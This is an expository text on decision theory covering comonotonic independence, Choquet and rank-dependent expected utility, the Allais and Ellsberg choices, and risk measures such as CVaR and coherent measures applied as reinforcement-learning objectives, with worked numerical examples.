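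### Comonotonic independence

Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, found a condition on preferences that permits such choices while still ruling out others. The outcomes of his acts are themselves lotteries with known probabilities. For example, the prize for picking the winning horse might be a ticket for a roulette wheel. Two acts can therefore be mixed state by state. In each state, the half-and-half mixture of f and h gives an even chance of f's prize or h's prize.

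*Comonotonic independence* requires the following. If the agent prefers f to g, and no two of the acts f, g and h rank a pair of states in opposite ways, then for any α strictly between 0 and 1 she prefers

αf + (1 − α)h to αg + (1 − α)h.

The ordinary independence axiom requires this for every h. Wakker (1990), in *Characterizing Optimism and Pessimism Directly through Comonotonicity*, explains that the restriction to comonotonic acts allows for hedging, as in the bets on the three horses. An agent who dislikes not knowing which state is true may value a mixture more because its outcomes differ less between states. Independence does not let this extra value affect her choices, but comonotonic independence does, because it applies only where mixing offers no hedge.

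Suppose that the agent's ranking of acts is complete, transitive and continuous, that she is not indifferent between all acts, and that she never prefers an act whose prize is worse in every state. Schmeidler proved that she then satisfies comonotonic independence if and only if some capacity v and some utility function u represent her preferences by the Choquet integral of utility. For an act with payoffs f₁, …, fₙ, ranked from best to worst, this is

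CEU(f) = π₁·u(f₁) + π₂·u(f₂) + … + πₙ·u(fₙ),

with the same decision weights πⱼ as before. This model is *Choquet expected utility*. Her preferences determine the capacity completely and the utility function up to its zero and unit. Once the lotteries have utilities, comonotonic independence amounts to comonotonic additivity of utilities, and Schmeidler's theorem of 1986 supplies the capacity.

Wakker also considers a comonotonicity restriction that covers only one side of the comparison. Suppose that mixing with h must preserve the preference for f over g whenever g and h are comonotonic, even if f and h are not. Mixing with h may then hedge f but cannot hedge g, so an agent who likes hedges has, if anything, more reason to choose the mixture with f. Wakker shows that, within Choquet expected utility, this stronger requirement holds exactly when the capacity is convex. If instead only f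 and h must be comonotonic, the requirement describes an agent with the opposite attitude, who never values a hedge.

Schmeidler's proof depends on lotteries that the agent evaluates by expected utility, with additive probabilities. Gilboa objected to building a theory of subjective belief on objective probabilities and derived the same representation from acts alone, as Savage had done for expected utility. He needed at least three outcomes, no two of which the agent considers equally good, where Savage needed two. With only two outcomes, every act is a bet on an event, and preferences among bets determine only the order of the events' capacities, so a third outcome is needed to determine how far apart they are.

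The closest counterpart to Savage's postulate is the *comonotonic sure-thing principle*. If two acts have the same payoff on an event, replacing it with another common payoff must not change the preference between them, as long as all four acts are comonotonic, meaning that they rank the states alike. Chew and Wakker (1996), in *The Comonotonic Sure-Thing Principle*, identify this as the property common to all rank-dependent models and study what it implies by itself. Under the usual ordering, continuity and monotonicity conditions, and with at least three events that matter, the value of an act is a sum over events in which each term depends on the payoff, the event and the set of better-ranked events. Each term need not factor into a weight times a utility, because the agent may value money differently in different states. Debreu proved the corresponding result for the full sure-thing principle,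 which is not limited to comonotonic acts.

### Weighting known probabilities

Ellsberg's problem concerns unknown probabilities, but psychologists had long suspected that people also distort known ones. The obvious way to model this is to apply a weighting function to the probability of each prize and value a lottery at

w(p₁)·u(x₁) + w(p₂)·u(x₂) + … + w(pₙ)·u(xₙ).

Ward Edwards considered this formula in the 1950s, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made it central to *prospect theory*, their 1979 account of how people choose between risks. The formula has a serious defect, because it can make an agent prefer a sure amount to a lottery that always pays more. With w(p) = p² and linear utility, it values an even chance of $100 or $99 at ¼·100 + ¼·99 = 49.75, so the agent would rather have $50 for certain.

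Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, shows that w(p) = p is the only weighting function that avoids the problem. For any other increasing w, there are probabilities p and q for which w(p + q) differs from w(p) + w(q). If w(p + q) is larger, a lottery that pays one prize with probability p and a slightly smaller one with probability q gains value when we lower the better prize to match the worse one. The two then become a single prize with probability p + q, and their joint weight jumps up although the payoff has fallen. If w(p + q) is smaller, the lottery's value drops suddenly when we raise the worse prize to match the better one. With w(p) = √p, for example, the agent values a lottery that pays $100 or $99 with equal probability at about $140.71 and would refuse a certain $140 for it.

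These choices violate *stochastic dominance*, the requirement that an agent never prefer one lottery to another that is at least as likely to reach any given level of payoff. Kahneman and Tversky knew of the problem and assumed that people discard dominated options before evaluating the rest, but this assumption led to intransitive choices.

John Quiggin's solution, published in 1982, was to apply the weighting function to cumulative probabilities. With the prizes ranked from best to worst, the *rank-dependent utility* of a lottery is

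RDU = w(p₁)·u(x₁) + [w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁)]·u(x₂) + … + [1 − w(p₁ + … + pₙ₋₁)]·u(xₙ).

The lottery over $100 and $99 now has the value ¼·100 + ¾·99 = 99.25, which lies between its two prizes. When the prizes merge, their weights merge too, without a jump. To see that the formula always respects stochastic dominance, we can write it in layers, as with the Choquet integral:

RDU = u(xₙ) + the sum of [u(xⱼ) − u(xⱼ₊₁)]·w(probability of at least xⱼ), for j from 1 to n − 1.

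If the probability of reaching every payoff level rises or stays the same, so does every weight in this sum.

Wakker argues that Quiggin's formula is also the more natural analogue of expected utility. Suppose the prizes are columns arranged side by side from best to worst, each with its payoff as the height and its probability as the width. Expected utility transforms the whole height of a column, measured from the horizontal axis. Quiggin's formula similarly transforms the whole distance from the vertical axis to the column's far edge, while the older formula transforms the width of each column separately. An agent who instead ranks the prizes from worst to best and uses the function 1 − w(1 − p) makes exactly the same choices.

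Quiggin's original axioms also implied w(½) = ½, which later versions dropped. That condition would exclude Ben, who gives an even chance of the better prize a weight of ¼. His function, w(p) = p², is convex, so he gives an event more weight as its outcome falls in the ranking. A concave function does the reverse. Tversky and Kahneman adopted Quiggin's method in 1992 and suggested a function that is concave for small probabilities and convex for large ones. It overweights both the best and the worst prizes, so it can describe someone who buys both lottery tickets and insurance.

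### The Allais choices

Maurice Allais asked people to make two choices. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. A draw from 100 numbered tickets can produce all four lotteries.

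| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| First gamble | $0 | $5m | $1m |
| 11% chance of $1m | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| 10% chance of $5m | $0 | $5m | $0 |

The two choices differ only in the last column, where the options in each pair pay the same. By the sure-thing principle, an agent who takes the certain $1 million must also take the 11% chance of $1 million.

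Now let w(p) = p², and let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 1.3. The sure million is worth 1. The first gamble is worth

w(0.10)·1.3 + [w(0.99) − w(0.10)]·1 = 0.013 + 0.9701 = 0.9831,

so the agent takes the sure million. In the second choice, the 11% chance is worth w(0.11)·1 = 0.0121 and the 10% chance is worth w(0.10)·1.3 = 0.013, so she takes the gamble. With the same utilities, an agent who maximises expected utility would take the gamble both times.

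The preference changes between the two choices because the weight on ticket 1 changes. In both choices, the riskier option gains 0.3 in utility on tickets 2–11, which have a combined weight of 0.01, and loses 1 on ticket 1. In the first choice, ticket 1 alone gives the worst result, so its weight is 1 − w(0.99) = 0.0199. In the second, 89 other tickets also pay nothing, and the weight of ticket 1 is only w(0.11) − w(0.10) = 0.0021. The weighted gain of 0.003 is therefore smaller than the weighted loss in the first choice but larger in the second. Comonotonic independence does not link the two choices, because tickets 12–100 pay more than ticket 1 in the first gamble but less than ticket 1 in the 11% chance of $1 million.

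### Money and utility

Menahem Yaari's dual theory, which Ben follows, is the special case of rank-dependent utility in which utility is linear in money. Yaari developed it because he considered attitude to wealth and attitude to risk to be distinct. His *dual independence* axiom requires that if an agent prefers one of two comonotonic acts to the other, averaging the payments of each with those of a third act, comonotonic with both, does not reverse the preference.

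Anna and Ben are each indifferent between $25 for certain and a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. If both options are averaged with a sure $100, the certain payment becomes $62.50 and the coin toss pays $100 or $50. Ben values the new gamble at ¼·100 + ¾·50 = 62.50, so he is still indifferent. Anna maximises the expected square root of the payment, which is about 8.54 for the gamble and 7.91 for the certain payment, so she now prefers to gamble. Her preferences satisfy independence when probabilities are mixed but violate it when payments are mixed, even though the sure $100 is comonotonic with both original options.

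An agent can have both a curved utility function and a weighting function. Suppose Carla has Anna's square-root utility and Ben's weights. She values the coin toss for $100 at ¼·10 = 2.5 in utility, which is equivalent to $6.25. If she also receives a sure $576, the payoffs become $676 and $576, whose square roots are 26 and 24, and she values them at 24.5 in utility, or $600.25. Additivity in money would give $576 + $6.25 = $582.25. Her valuation is comonotonically additive only when utilities are added. If the utility of both results of the coin toss rises by 3, so that it pays $169 or $9, its value rises from 2.5 to 5.5.

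Axioms that mix amounts of money characterise only agents like Ben. Laeven and Stadje (2023), in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity*, instead use "subjective mixtures", which average the utilities of two payments. For Anna, the equal mixture of $100 and nothing is $25, because $25 has a utility of 5, halfway between 10 and 0. They note that economists now consider neither linearity in money nor linearity in probabilities fully adequate for describing individuals, though Yaari thought linearity in money suited a profit-maximising firm.

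### How the two models are related

Rank-dependent utility is Choquet expected utility with the capacity v(A) = w(P(A)), where P is the known probability. The converse needs an extra condition, because an agent with a capacity v can maximize Choquet expected utility without using the states' known probabilities. Wakker (1990), *Under Stochastic Dominance Choquet-Expected Utility and Anticipated Utility Are Identical*, shows that stochastic dominance is enough. "Anticipated utility" is Quiggin's original name for rank-dependent utility.

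Suppose first that she is indifferent between any two acts that produce the same lottery. If A and B are equally likely, bets on A and B produce the same lottery, so v(A) = v(B). The capacity therefore depends only on probability, and v(A) = w(P(A)) for some function w. This function need not be increasing. In a race between two horses with chances of 0.6 and 0.4, capacities of 0.3 and 0.5 satisfy every condition so far, but she would rather bet on the less likely winner. Stochastic dominance excludes this, because a bet on the favourite has a higher chance of winning the same prize. Wakker proves that, given known probabilities and stochastic dominance, Choquet expected utility and rank-dependent utility are the same model.

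When probabilities are not known, Choquet expected utility is strictly more general than rank-dependent utility, as Ellsberg's urns show. If the capacities of 0.5 and 0.4 came from a single increasing function of some probability, each colour from A would have to be more probable than the same colour from B, which is impossible. So no version of rank-dependent utility with one probability and one weighting function can describe the usual choices between the urns. However, Schmeidler's original version of Choquet expected utility evaluates lotteries with known probabilities by expected utility, so it cannot explain the Allais choices, as Laeven and Stadje point out.

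### Buchak's defence of rank-dependent choice

Quiggin wanted to describe how people choose. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), defended the same formula as an account of how a rational agent may choose. She calls it *risk-weighted expected utility* and writes it from the worst outcome upwards. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which is the least the agent can get, and adds each possible improvement in utility multiplied by r(p). Here p is the probability of getting at least that improvement, and r is Buchak's *risk function*, which is algebraically the same as Quiggin's w.

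For Buchak, utility represents what the agent wants and probability represents what she believes, but these do not determine how she should pursue her aims. One person may prioritize avoiding bad outcomes, while another may accept a worse minimum for a chance of something excellent. The risk function describes this attitude. If it is convex, as Ben's is, improvements that the agent is unlikely to get are given less weight than their probability.

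Defenders of expected utility object that anything the agent cares about should already be part of the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a sure million may be much worse than winning nothing in the second Allais choice, where disappointment was likely anyway. If these are two different outcomes, the Allais choices no longer violate the sure-thing principle. With the utilities used above, the first gamble has an expected utility of 1.02 plus 0.01 times the utility of winning nothing with regret. The agent takes the sure million only if that utility is below −2, which means that regret must lower her utility by more than twice as much as winning a million raises it.

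Buchak accepts such a redescription for people who really feel that regret. She replies that others care about features of the gamble itself, such as its minimum or its spread, which do not belong to any single outcome. These people would not consider the result any worse once they had it. A defender of expected utility could still include the whole gamble in the description of each outcome, but then two different gambles would never share an outcome, and no preferences could violate the sure-thing principle.

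The reply rebuts the claim that rank-dependent preferences are always expected utility preferences with badly described outcomes. It does not show that it is reasonable to care about a gamble's spread, which someone may deny on the grounds that a gamble yields only one of its prizes. Buchak must also answer the objection that an agent who cares about spread does badly when choices come in stages.

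### A direct test of comonotonic independence

The Allais choices show that people violate independence where comonotonic independence permits it, but not that they obey comonotonic independence where it does apply. Wakker, Erev and Weber (1994), in *Comonotonic Independence*, compared the two conditions directly in an experiment. In it, 84 psychology students chose between gambles on a card drawn from a deck numbered 1 to 100. At the end, the experimenters picked one of each student's choices at random and played it for real money.

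The experiment had six sets of four pairs. Each pair had a safer and a riskier gamble that both paid the same amount c on some of the cards, and only c changed within a set. The payoffs in the first set were as follows.

| Gamble | Cards 1–55 | Cards 56–80 | Cards 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | c | $6.00 | $7.00 |
| Riskier | c | $4.50 | $9.00 |

The common payoff c was $0.50, $3.50, $6.50 or $9.50. Under expected utility, a student's choice should be the same in all four pairs. Under rank-dependent utility, it should be the same for $0.50 and $3.50, since c is the lowest payoff in both cases. Raising c to $6.50 makes cards 56–80 the worst cards to draw, which changes their decision weight from w(0.45) − w(0.20) to 1 − w(0.75), so the choice may change too. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimated weighting function, an average person should take the riskier gamble in the first two pairs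 and the safer one in the last two.

Each set allowed three comparisons between neighbouring pairs. In one, c kept its rank, so comonotonic independence applied, and in the other two its rank changed. If rank makes no difference, about a third of all violations of independence should occur in the comparisons where c kept its rank. If rank dependence explains why people violate independence, the share should be smaller.

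The students saw every pair of gambles twice. Wakker and colleagues counted a strong violation when a student chose the safer gamble both times in one pair and the riskier gamble both times in the neighbouring pair. They counted a weak violation when a student chose the same gamble both times in one pair but chose each gamble once in the other.

| | All violations | Where c kept its rank | Expected there if rank makes no difference |
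|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95 | 33 | 31.7 |
| Weak | 613 | 205 | 204.3 |

Comonotonic independence did no better than full independence. Assuming a particular shape for the weighting function helped little. Tversky and Kahneman's shape did best, but its 60 strong violations were not significantly fewer than the 63 or so expected by chance.

The students' inconsistency complicates the result. They made the same choice on both occasions in only 67% of pairs, when choosing at random would have given 50%. Wakker and colleagues had made the gambles close in value so that a small change in weights could reverse a preference, and many students may have been nearly indifferent. To allow for this, the researchers assumed a constant error rate of about 21% per choice. Errors alone should then produce about 56 strong violations in the comparisons where the rank of c changed. The students produced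 62. If everyone had followed Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, there would have been about 224. The constant error rate is a simplification, since students were less consistent when their preferences were weaker, but this is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 62 and 224.

The same experiment did reproduce the Allais pattern. In two of the sets, one value of c turned the safer gamble into a certain payment. The 22 students who saw the gambles in the usual format, with equal payoffs combined into one line, made nine strong violations in these sets. Seven were in the direction that Allais had found, and only one violated comonotonic independence. Noise therefore did not hide the effect when one option was certain. Estimated weighting functions are steep near 0 and 1 and fairly straight in between, so rank may affect choices mainly when an option is certain or nearly so. Wakker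 and colleagues concluded that the situations in which rank-dependent models improve on expected utility would need to be identified. Their gambles had known probabilities, small stakes and no losses, so the result does not apply to Ellsberg's urns.

Rank-dependent utility remained in use as a description of behaviour after the experiment. Laeven and Stadje cite 2016 work by Glenn Harrison and Todd Swarthout in which it was the most important alternative to expected utility for choices with known probabilities. The two findings are compatible, because a model can be the best available alternative overall even if its central condition fares no better than independence on gambles far from certainty.

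### Models for both kinds of uncertainty

Recent theoretical work tries to account for both Allais's and Ellsberg's choices with one model. *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2025) gives axioms for a model that Tversky and Craig Fox introduced in 1995. The agent first assigns each event A a capacity ν(A), equal to the event's probability if that is known, and then applies a weighting function g. She ranks acts by the Choquet integral of utility with respect to g(ν(A)).

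If g(p) = p² and each colour from urn B has ν = 0.4, a bet on urn B has a decision weight of 0.16 and a bet on urn A has a weight of 0.25. The agent prefers urn A and also makes the Allais choices. An observer can separate the two attitudes by finding the *matching probability* of an event. The agent is indifferent between winning a prize with this known probability and winning the same prize if the event occurs. For red from urn B, the matching probability is 0.4 whatever g is, because the agent applies g to both options. Van Oosten and Wang take the known probabilities as given and derive the existence of matching probabilities from monotonicity and continuity conditions. Buchak, who published axioms for the same model in 2025, assumes that matching probabilities exist but does not take the known probabilities as given.

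In the March 2026 version of their paper, Laeven and Stadje weaken comonotonic independence. Their agent evaluates known risks by rank-dependent utility but considers many probability distributions over the remaining states. For each distribution, the agent computes an expected value and adds a penalty that is larger for less plausible distributions. The act's value is the lowest of these totals. Adding a comonotonic act can then change how much depends on the unknown probabilities, even though it offers no hedge. They therefore require independence only when the added act is comonotonic and has a known distribution.

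They also cite a 2009 result by Mark Machina that affects Choquet expected utility more directly. Machina constructed choice problems like Ellsberg's that are as paradoxical for Choquet expected utility as the original urns are for expected utility. The difficulty arises because the model keeps part of the sure-thing principle, namely separability over events when the ranking of the states does not change.

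## Conditional value-at-risk and other learning criteria as rank-dependent objectives

A designer who trains a program can choose its weighting function, whereas an economist has to estimate a person's from her choices. When utility is linear, payoffs enter the formula unchanged, and rank-dependent utility is what risk managers call a *distortion risk measure*. Ben's rule is an example. *Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics* (Pachal, Maniyar and Prashanth, 2025) uses a criterion of this kind as the objective in reinforcement learning, so that training searches for the policy whose return has the highest distorted value.

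A distortion risk measure is a weighted average of the return's quantiles. The u-quantile q(u) is the lowest number x such that the return is x or less with probability at least u. If the weighting function w has a derivative w′, the value is

∫ q(u)·w′(1 − u) du, for u from 0 to 1.

About 1 − u of the probability lies above the u-quantile, so w′(1 − u) is the decision weight per unit of probability at that point. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) uses an equivalent definition in a method for inferring rewards from demonstrations. It proves that if every distortion risk measure values one return at least as highly as another, the first stochastically dominates the second. Rank-dependent criteria always respect dominance, so the choice of weighting function affects the ranking of two policies only when neither dominates the other.

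### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

The *value-at-risk* of a return at level a is its a-quantile, VaRₐ = q(a). *Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) at level a is the average of the quantiles up to that point,

CVaRₐ = (1/a) · ∫ q(u) du, for u from 0 to a.

CVaR is also called expected shortfall or average value-at-risk, and conventions for defining it differ. In *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea (2022) define value-at-risk and CVaR for costs, so their CVaR with threshold 0.9 averages the worst 10% of outcomes. They apply it again at every step, because an agent that applies it only once, to the total cost, may later want to abandon its plan.

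Suppose a policy's return is equally likely to be −10, 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 or 20. The mean is 6.6. The value-at-risk at level 0.2 is 0. The worst fifth of the outcomes is −10 and 0, so CVaR at that level is their average, −5.

At level 0.25, the worst quarter of the distribution includes −10, 0 and half of the probability of 2, so CVaR is (0.1·(−10) + 0.1·0 + 0.05·2)/0.25 = −3.6. Averaging every return up to the value-at-risk would count the 2 in full and give about −2.7. An outcome's probability is often split this way when a model consists of scenarios or samples, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* derives CVaR's properties for these cases.

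To express CVaR as rank-dependent utility, we need a weighting function that gives no weight to the best 1 − a of the probability and spreads all the weight evenly over the rest. This function is

w(p) = max(0, (p − (1 − a))/a).

The probability weighting function for CVaR is zero until p reaches 1 − a and then rises with slope 1/a, so the integral over quantiles reduces to the definition of CVaR. Kusuoka (2001), in *On Law Invariant Coherent Risk Measures*, gives the mirror image for losses, min(p/a, 1), where p is the probability of losing more than a given amount.

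For the ten returns at level 0.2, the probability of getting at least 2 is 0.8, and w(0.8) = 0, so the eight best returns have no weight. The return 0 has a decision weight of w(0.9) − w(0.8) = 0.5, and −10 has a weight of w(1) − w(0.9) = 0.5. The value is 0.5·0 + 0.5·(−10) = −5, as before.

The capacity v(A) = w(P(A)) is convex because w is convex. For any events A and B, adding the part of A outside B raises the probability of B and of "A and B" by the same amount. Since B is at least as probable as "A and B", and w is at least as steep at higher probabilities, v(A or B) − v(B) ≥ v(A) − v(A and B), which is the condition for v to be convex. CVaR is therefore a Choquet integral with a convex capacity.

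### CVaR as a maximum and as a worst case

Tyrrell Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) introduced a way to optimise a portfolio's CVaR that often reduces the calculation to linear programming. For gains, their formula is

CVaRₐ(X) = the maximum over c of { c − E[max(c − X, 0)]/a }.

The formula takes a target c and subtracts the average shortfall below it, divided by a. Raising c by a small amount increases the first term by that amount. It also increases the shortfall in every state where X is already below c, so the subtracted term grows by P(X < c)/a times that amount. Raising the target therefore increases the total as long as P(X < c) is less than a, which makes the value-at-risk the best target. The results for the ten returns at level 0.2 are as follows.

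| Target c | Average shortfall | c minus the shortfall divided by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | −10 |
| −5 | 0.5 | −7.5 |
| 0 | 1.0 | −5 |
| 2 | 1.4 | −5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | −6 |

The maximum is again −5. Every target from 0 to 2 attains it, because returns of 0 or less have a total probability of exactly one fifth and the next larger return is 2.

For a fixed target c, the expression is an ordinary expected utility, with a utility function that has slope 1/a below c and is flat above it. Maximizing over c makes the objective differ from expected utility, because the best target, and therefore the utility function, depends on the lottery.

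A further formula follows from the core, because the Choquet integral for a convex capacity is the lowest expected value over the probabilities in it. For CVaR, a probability Q is in the core if Q(A) ≥ 1 − (1 − P(A))/a for every event A. If B is the event that A does not occur, this becomes

Q(B) ≤ P(B)/a.

Q may therefore make any event more likely than P does, but by a factor of at most 1/a. Equivalently, the density of Q relative to P never exceeds 1/a, and CVaR at level a is the worst expected return over all such Q. At level 0.2 the factor is 5, so no single return can have a probability above 0.5. The worst Q puts probability 0.5 on −10 and 0.5 on 0, which gives an expected return of −5. An agent that maximises CVaR at this level behaves as if it maximised the expected return but allowed for a model that understates the probability of bad events by a factor of up to five.

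### A comparison of criteria

The table applies nine criteria to the ten returns. Criteria with a level use a = 0.2, those with repeated draws use n = 2, and the entropic and mean-variance criteria use a risk-aversion strength of 0.1. The spectral measure shown is an equal mixture of the mean and CVaR.

| Criterion | Weighting function w(p) | Value of the ten returns | Comonotonically additive? | Satisfies independence? |
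|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | p | 6.6 | yes | yes |
| Value-at-risk | 0 up to 1 − a, then 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| CVaR | max(0, (p − (1 − a))/a) | −5 | yes | no |
| Spectral measure | any convex w | 0.8 | yes | no, except for the mean |
| Worst of n draws | pⁿ | 2.22 | yes | no |
| Best of n draws | 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ | 10.98 | yes | no |
| Entropic | none | 3.21 | no | yes |
| Entropic value-at-risk | none | −7.97 | no | no |
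| Mean minus variance penalty | none | 0.36 | no | no |

The first six criteria are averages of quantiles. Kusuoka proves that, at every level, the quantile of the sum of two comonotonic returns equals the sum of their quantiles, so the same must hold for any fixed weighted average of quantiles.

CVaR violates independence because mixing lotteries changes which outcomes are in the worst share. At level 0.2, an agent is indifferent between the ten returns and a sure −5. Suppose a fair coin now decides whether she gets the option she chose or a sure −5. If she chose the sure −5, nothing changes. If she chose the ten returns, she now gets −10 with probability 0.05 and −5 with probability 0.5, so the worst fifth consists of 0.05 of −10 and 0.15 of −5. The CVaR of this mixture is −6.25, so she is no longer indifferent. If she instead averages each of the ten returns with −5, the CVaR stays at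 −5, because a constant is comonotonic with every random variable.

Value-at-risk fails in a different way. At level 0.2, it ranks a sure 0 above a lottery that pays 1 with probability 0.7 and −1 otherwise. Mixing each half and half with a sure 100 leaves the value-at-risk of the first at 0 but raises that of the second to 1, which reverses the preference. Quantiles do keep a weaker property. Wang and Wu (2022) note in *Quasi-convexity in mixtures for generalized rank-dependent functions* that any probability mixture of two lotteries with the same quantile also has that quantile. The mixture worth −6.25 shows that CVaR lacks even this property.

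The *entropic* criterion is the sure amount that an agent with exponential utility considers as good as the lottery,

Entᵦ(X) = −(1/β) · ln E[exp(−βX)],

where β > 0 measures risk aversion. It ranks lotteries by expected utility, so it satisfies independence. It is not comonotonically additive, since even doubling a bet does not double its value. With β = 0.1, a coin toss for 10 or nothing is worth 3.80, but a single coin toss for 20 or nothing is worth 5.66, not 7.60. The entropic criterion is instead additive for statistically independent returns, because the expectation of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expectations. Two separate coin tosses for 10 are together worth exactly 7.60.

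The entropic criterion and CVaR thus have opposite entries in the last two columns. These entries apply to the returns themselves, not to their utilities. When outcomes are measured in utility, the entropic criterion is an ordinary expectation, so it is additive for all acts.

Among continuous criteria that respond positively to sure gains, only the mean is both comonotonically additive and consistent with expected utility. A comonotonically additive criterion rises by 5 when every return rises by 5, and doubles when every return doubles. Under expected utility, only linear and exponential utility functions satisfy the first condition, and the exponential ones fail the second. Wang and Wu prove that a criterion must also be the mean if sure additions raise its value one for one and the value of a combination is never below the average value of its parts, whether the agent averages the payoffs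 of two acts or tosses a coin between two lotteries. CVaR meets the condition on combinations for averaged payoffs but not for coin tosses.

*Entropic value-at-risk* combines the entropic criteria for all degrees of risk aversion,

EVaRₐ(X) = the supremum over β > 0 of { Entᵦ(X) − ln(1/a)/β }.

It too is a worst-case expectation, but it limits the relative entropy of Q with respect to P (a measure of how far the two distributions differ) to ln(1/a), rather than limiting the density to 1/a. It can shift more probability than CVaR to a single very bad outcome, which is why its value for the ten returns is lower. With three equally likely horses and a level of 0.8, it gives about 0.06 to (1, 0, 0) and 0.34 to (1, 1, 0), but about 0.47 to their sum (2, 1, 0), instead of the 0.40 that additivity would require. The two acts are comonotonic, but no single distribution is the worst for both, because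 the worst for (1, 0, 0) gives horses 2 and 3 equal probability, whereas the worst for (1, 1, 0) gives horses 1 and 2 equal probability.

The mean-variance criterion has a more serious defect, because it can reject a free chance to win money. The coin toss for $100 that Anna and Ben each value at $25 has a mean of 50 and a variance of 2,500. With a penalty of 0.1 times the variance, its value is 50 − 250 = −200, so the agent would rather have nothing. An expected utility agent who prefers more money to less could never make this choice, so the criterion also violates independence.

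The *Gini deviation*, half the average gap between two independent draws, measures spread and avoids the problem. Pachal and colleagues list it as the distortion p − p². It is comonotonically additive, although it is not a distortion risk measure in the narrow sense because p − p² rises and then falls. Subtracting it from the mean leaves p − (p − p²) = p², which is Ben's weighting function, so Ben penalises spread without ever preferring a dominated gamble. For the ten returns, the mean is 6.6 and the Gini deviation is 4.38, so Ben's value is 6.6 − 4.38 = 2.22.

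### The best and the worst of several draws

Ben's rule values a lottery at the expected value of the worse of two independent draws. More generally, the chance that n independent draws are all at least x is the nth power of the chance that one is, so a criterion with w(p) = pⁿ gives the expected value of the worst of n draws. Ben values the coin toss at $25 because two tosses both win $100 with probability ¼.

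If a single draw reaches x with probability p, at least one of n independent draws does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Using this expression as the probability weighting function therefore gives the expected value of the best of n draws. Pachal and colleagues list the n = 2 case as "dual power". The same function applies to a program that makes n independent attempts at a task and keeps the highest-scoring one. If the designer counts only the kept attempt, the program's objective is rank-dependent, even if nobody intended to build in an attitude to risk.

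This attitude is risk-seeking, because 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is concave and gives the best outcomes extra weight. The ten returns have a mean of 6.6, but the better of two draws has a mean of 10.98, so with two draws a policy with these returns would score higher than one that always returns 8. As n grows, the value approaches the best possible return, 20, however unlikely a single attempt is to achieve it.

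Repeated draws also make comonotonic additivity easy to see. If n states are drawn at random and the acts f and g are comonotonic, some drawn state is the best for f, for g and for f + g at once, so the best payoffs of f and g add up to the best payoff of f + g. If f and g hedge each other, the best draw for one may be a poor draw for the other, and the best payoff of f + g can then be less than the sum of their best payoffs.

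### The axioms of coherent risk measures

Banks and regulators needed to decide how much capital a risky position requires. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties for a measure of this kind and called the measures that have them *coherent*. The word has a different meaning in de Finetti's work on betting. Their measures assign higher numbers to greater risks. With the sign reversed, so that ρ(X) is the value of a gain X, the axioms are:

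- Monotonicity: if X pays at least as much as Y in every state, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y).
- Translation invariance: ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c for every constant c.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λX) = λ·ρ(X) for every λ > 0.
- Superadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

Translation invariance lets a regulator read the measure as an amount of money, since adding c in cash to a position reduces the capital required by c. Superadditivity, which becomes subadditivity when the numbers measure risk, means that combining two positions never requires more capital than holding them separately.

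Every distortion risk measure has the first three properties, because they follow from monotonicity, normalisation and comonotonic additivity. Such a measure is superadditive exactly when w is convex. Wang and Wu list other conditions equivalent to convexity, including that the criterion never ranks X above Y if every expected utility maximiser with a concave utility function finds Y at least as good. Of the criteria in the table, the mean, CVaR, the spectral measures, the worst of n draws and entropic value-at-risk are coherent. Value-at-risk and the best of n draws are not superadditive, the entropic criterion is not positively homogeneous, and the mean-variance criterion is not monotone.

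Artzner and colleagues also showed that every coherent measure on finitely many states is scenario-based, meaning that it values a position at its lowest expected value over a fixed set of probability distributions. Delbaen (2000), in *Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces*, extended the definition to general probability spaces and related coherent measures to distorted probabilities and to convex games, the game-theoretic counterpart of convex capacities.

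Some coherent risk measures are not Choquet integrals, including entropic value-at-risk and the earlier rule that takes the lower of two expected values. Ekeland, Galichon and Henry (2021) explain why comonotonic additivity is still a natural further requirement. Economists associate subadditivity with hedging, but comonotonic risks have the worst possible dependence and so don't hedge each other. There is therefore no reason for a combination of them to need less capital than the separate positions.

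CVaR meets this requirement and the four axioms. Wang and Zitikis (2020) call it expected shortfall and describe it as the most important risk measure in banking practice, following a change in regulation.

### Kusuoka's theorem

A measure is *law-invariant*, or distribution-based, if it gives the same value to any two returns with the same probability distribution. Kusuoka's theorem states that a coherent measure is law-invariant and comonotonically additive exactly when it is a mixture of CVaRs,

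ρ(X) = the average of CVaRₐ(X) over levels a from 0 to 1,

with some fixed distribution of weight over the levels. At level 1 CVaR is the mean, and at level 0 it is the worst outcome. The theorem assumes that no single state has positive probability. It also requires the *Fatou property*, a continuity condition. In terms of gains, it says that if uniformly bounded returns converge in probability to X, their values cannot settle at a level above the value of X. Kusuoka also proves that different distributions of weight always give different measures.

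The spectral measures in the table, which Coache and colleagues define as mixtures of CVaRs, are therefore the only ones that satisfy all these requirements.

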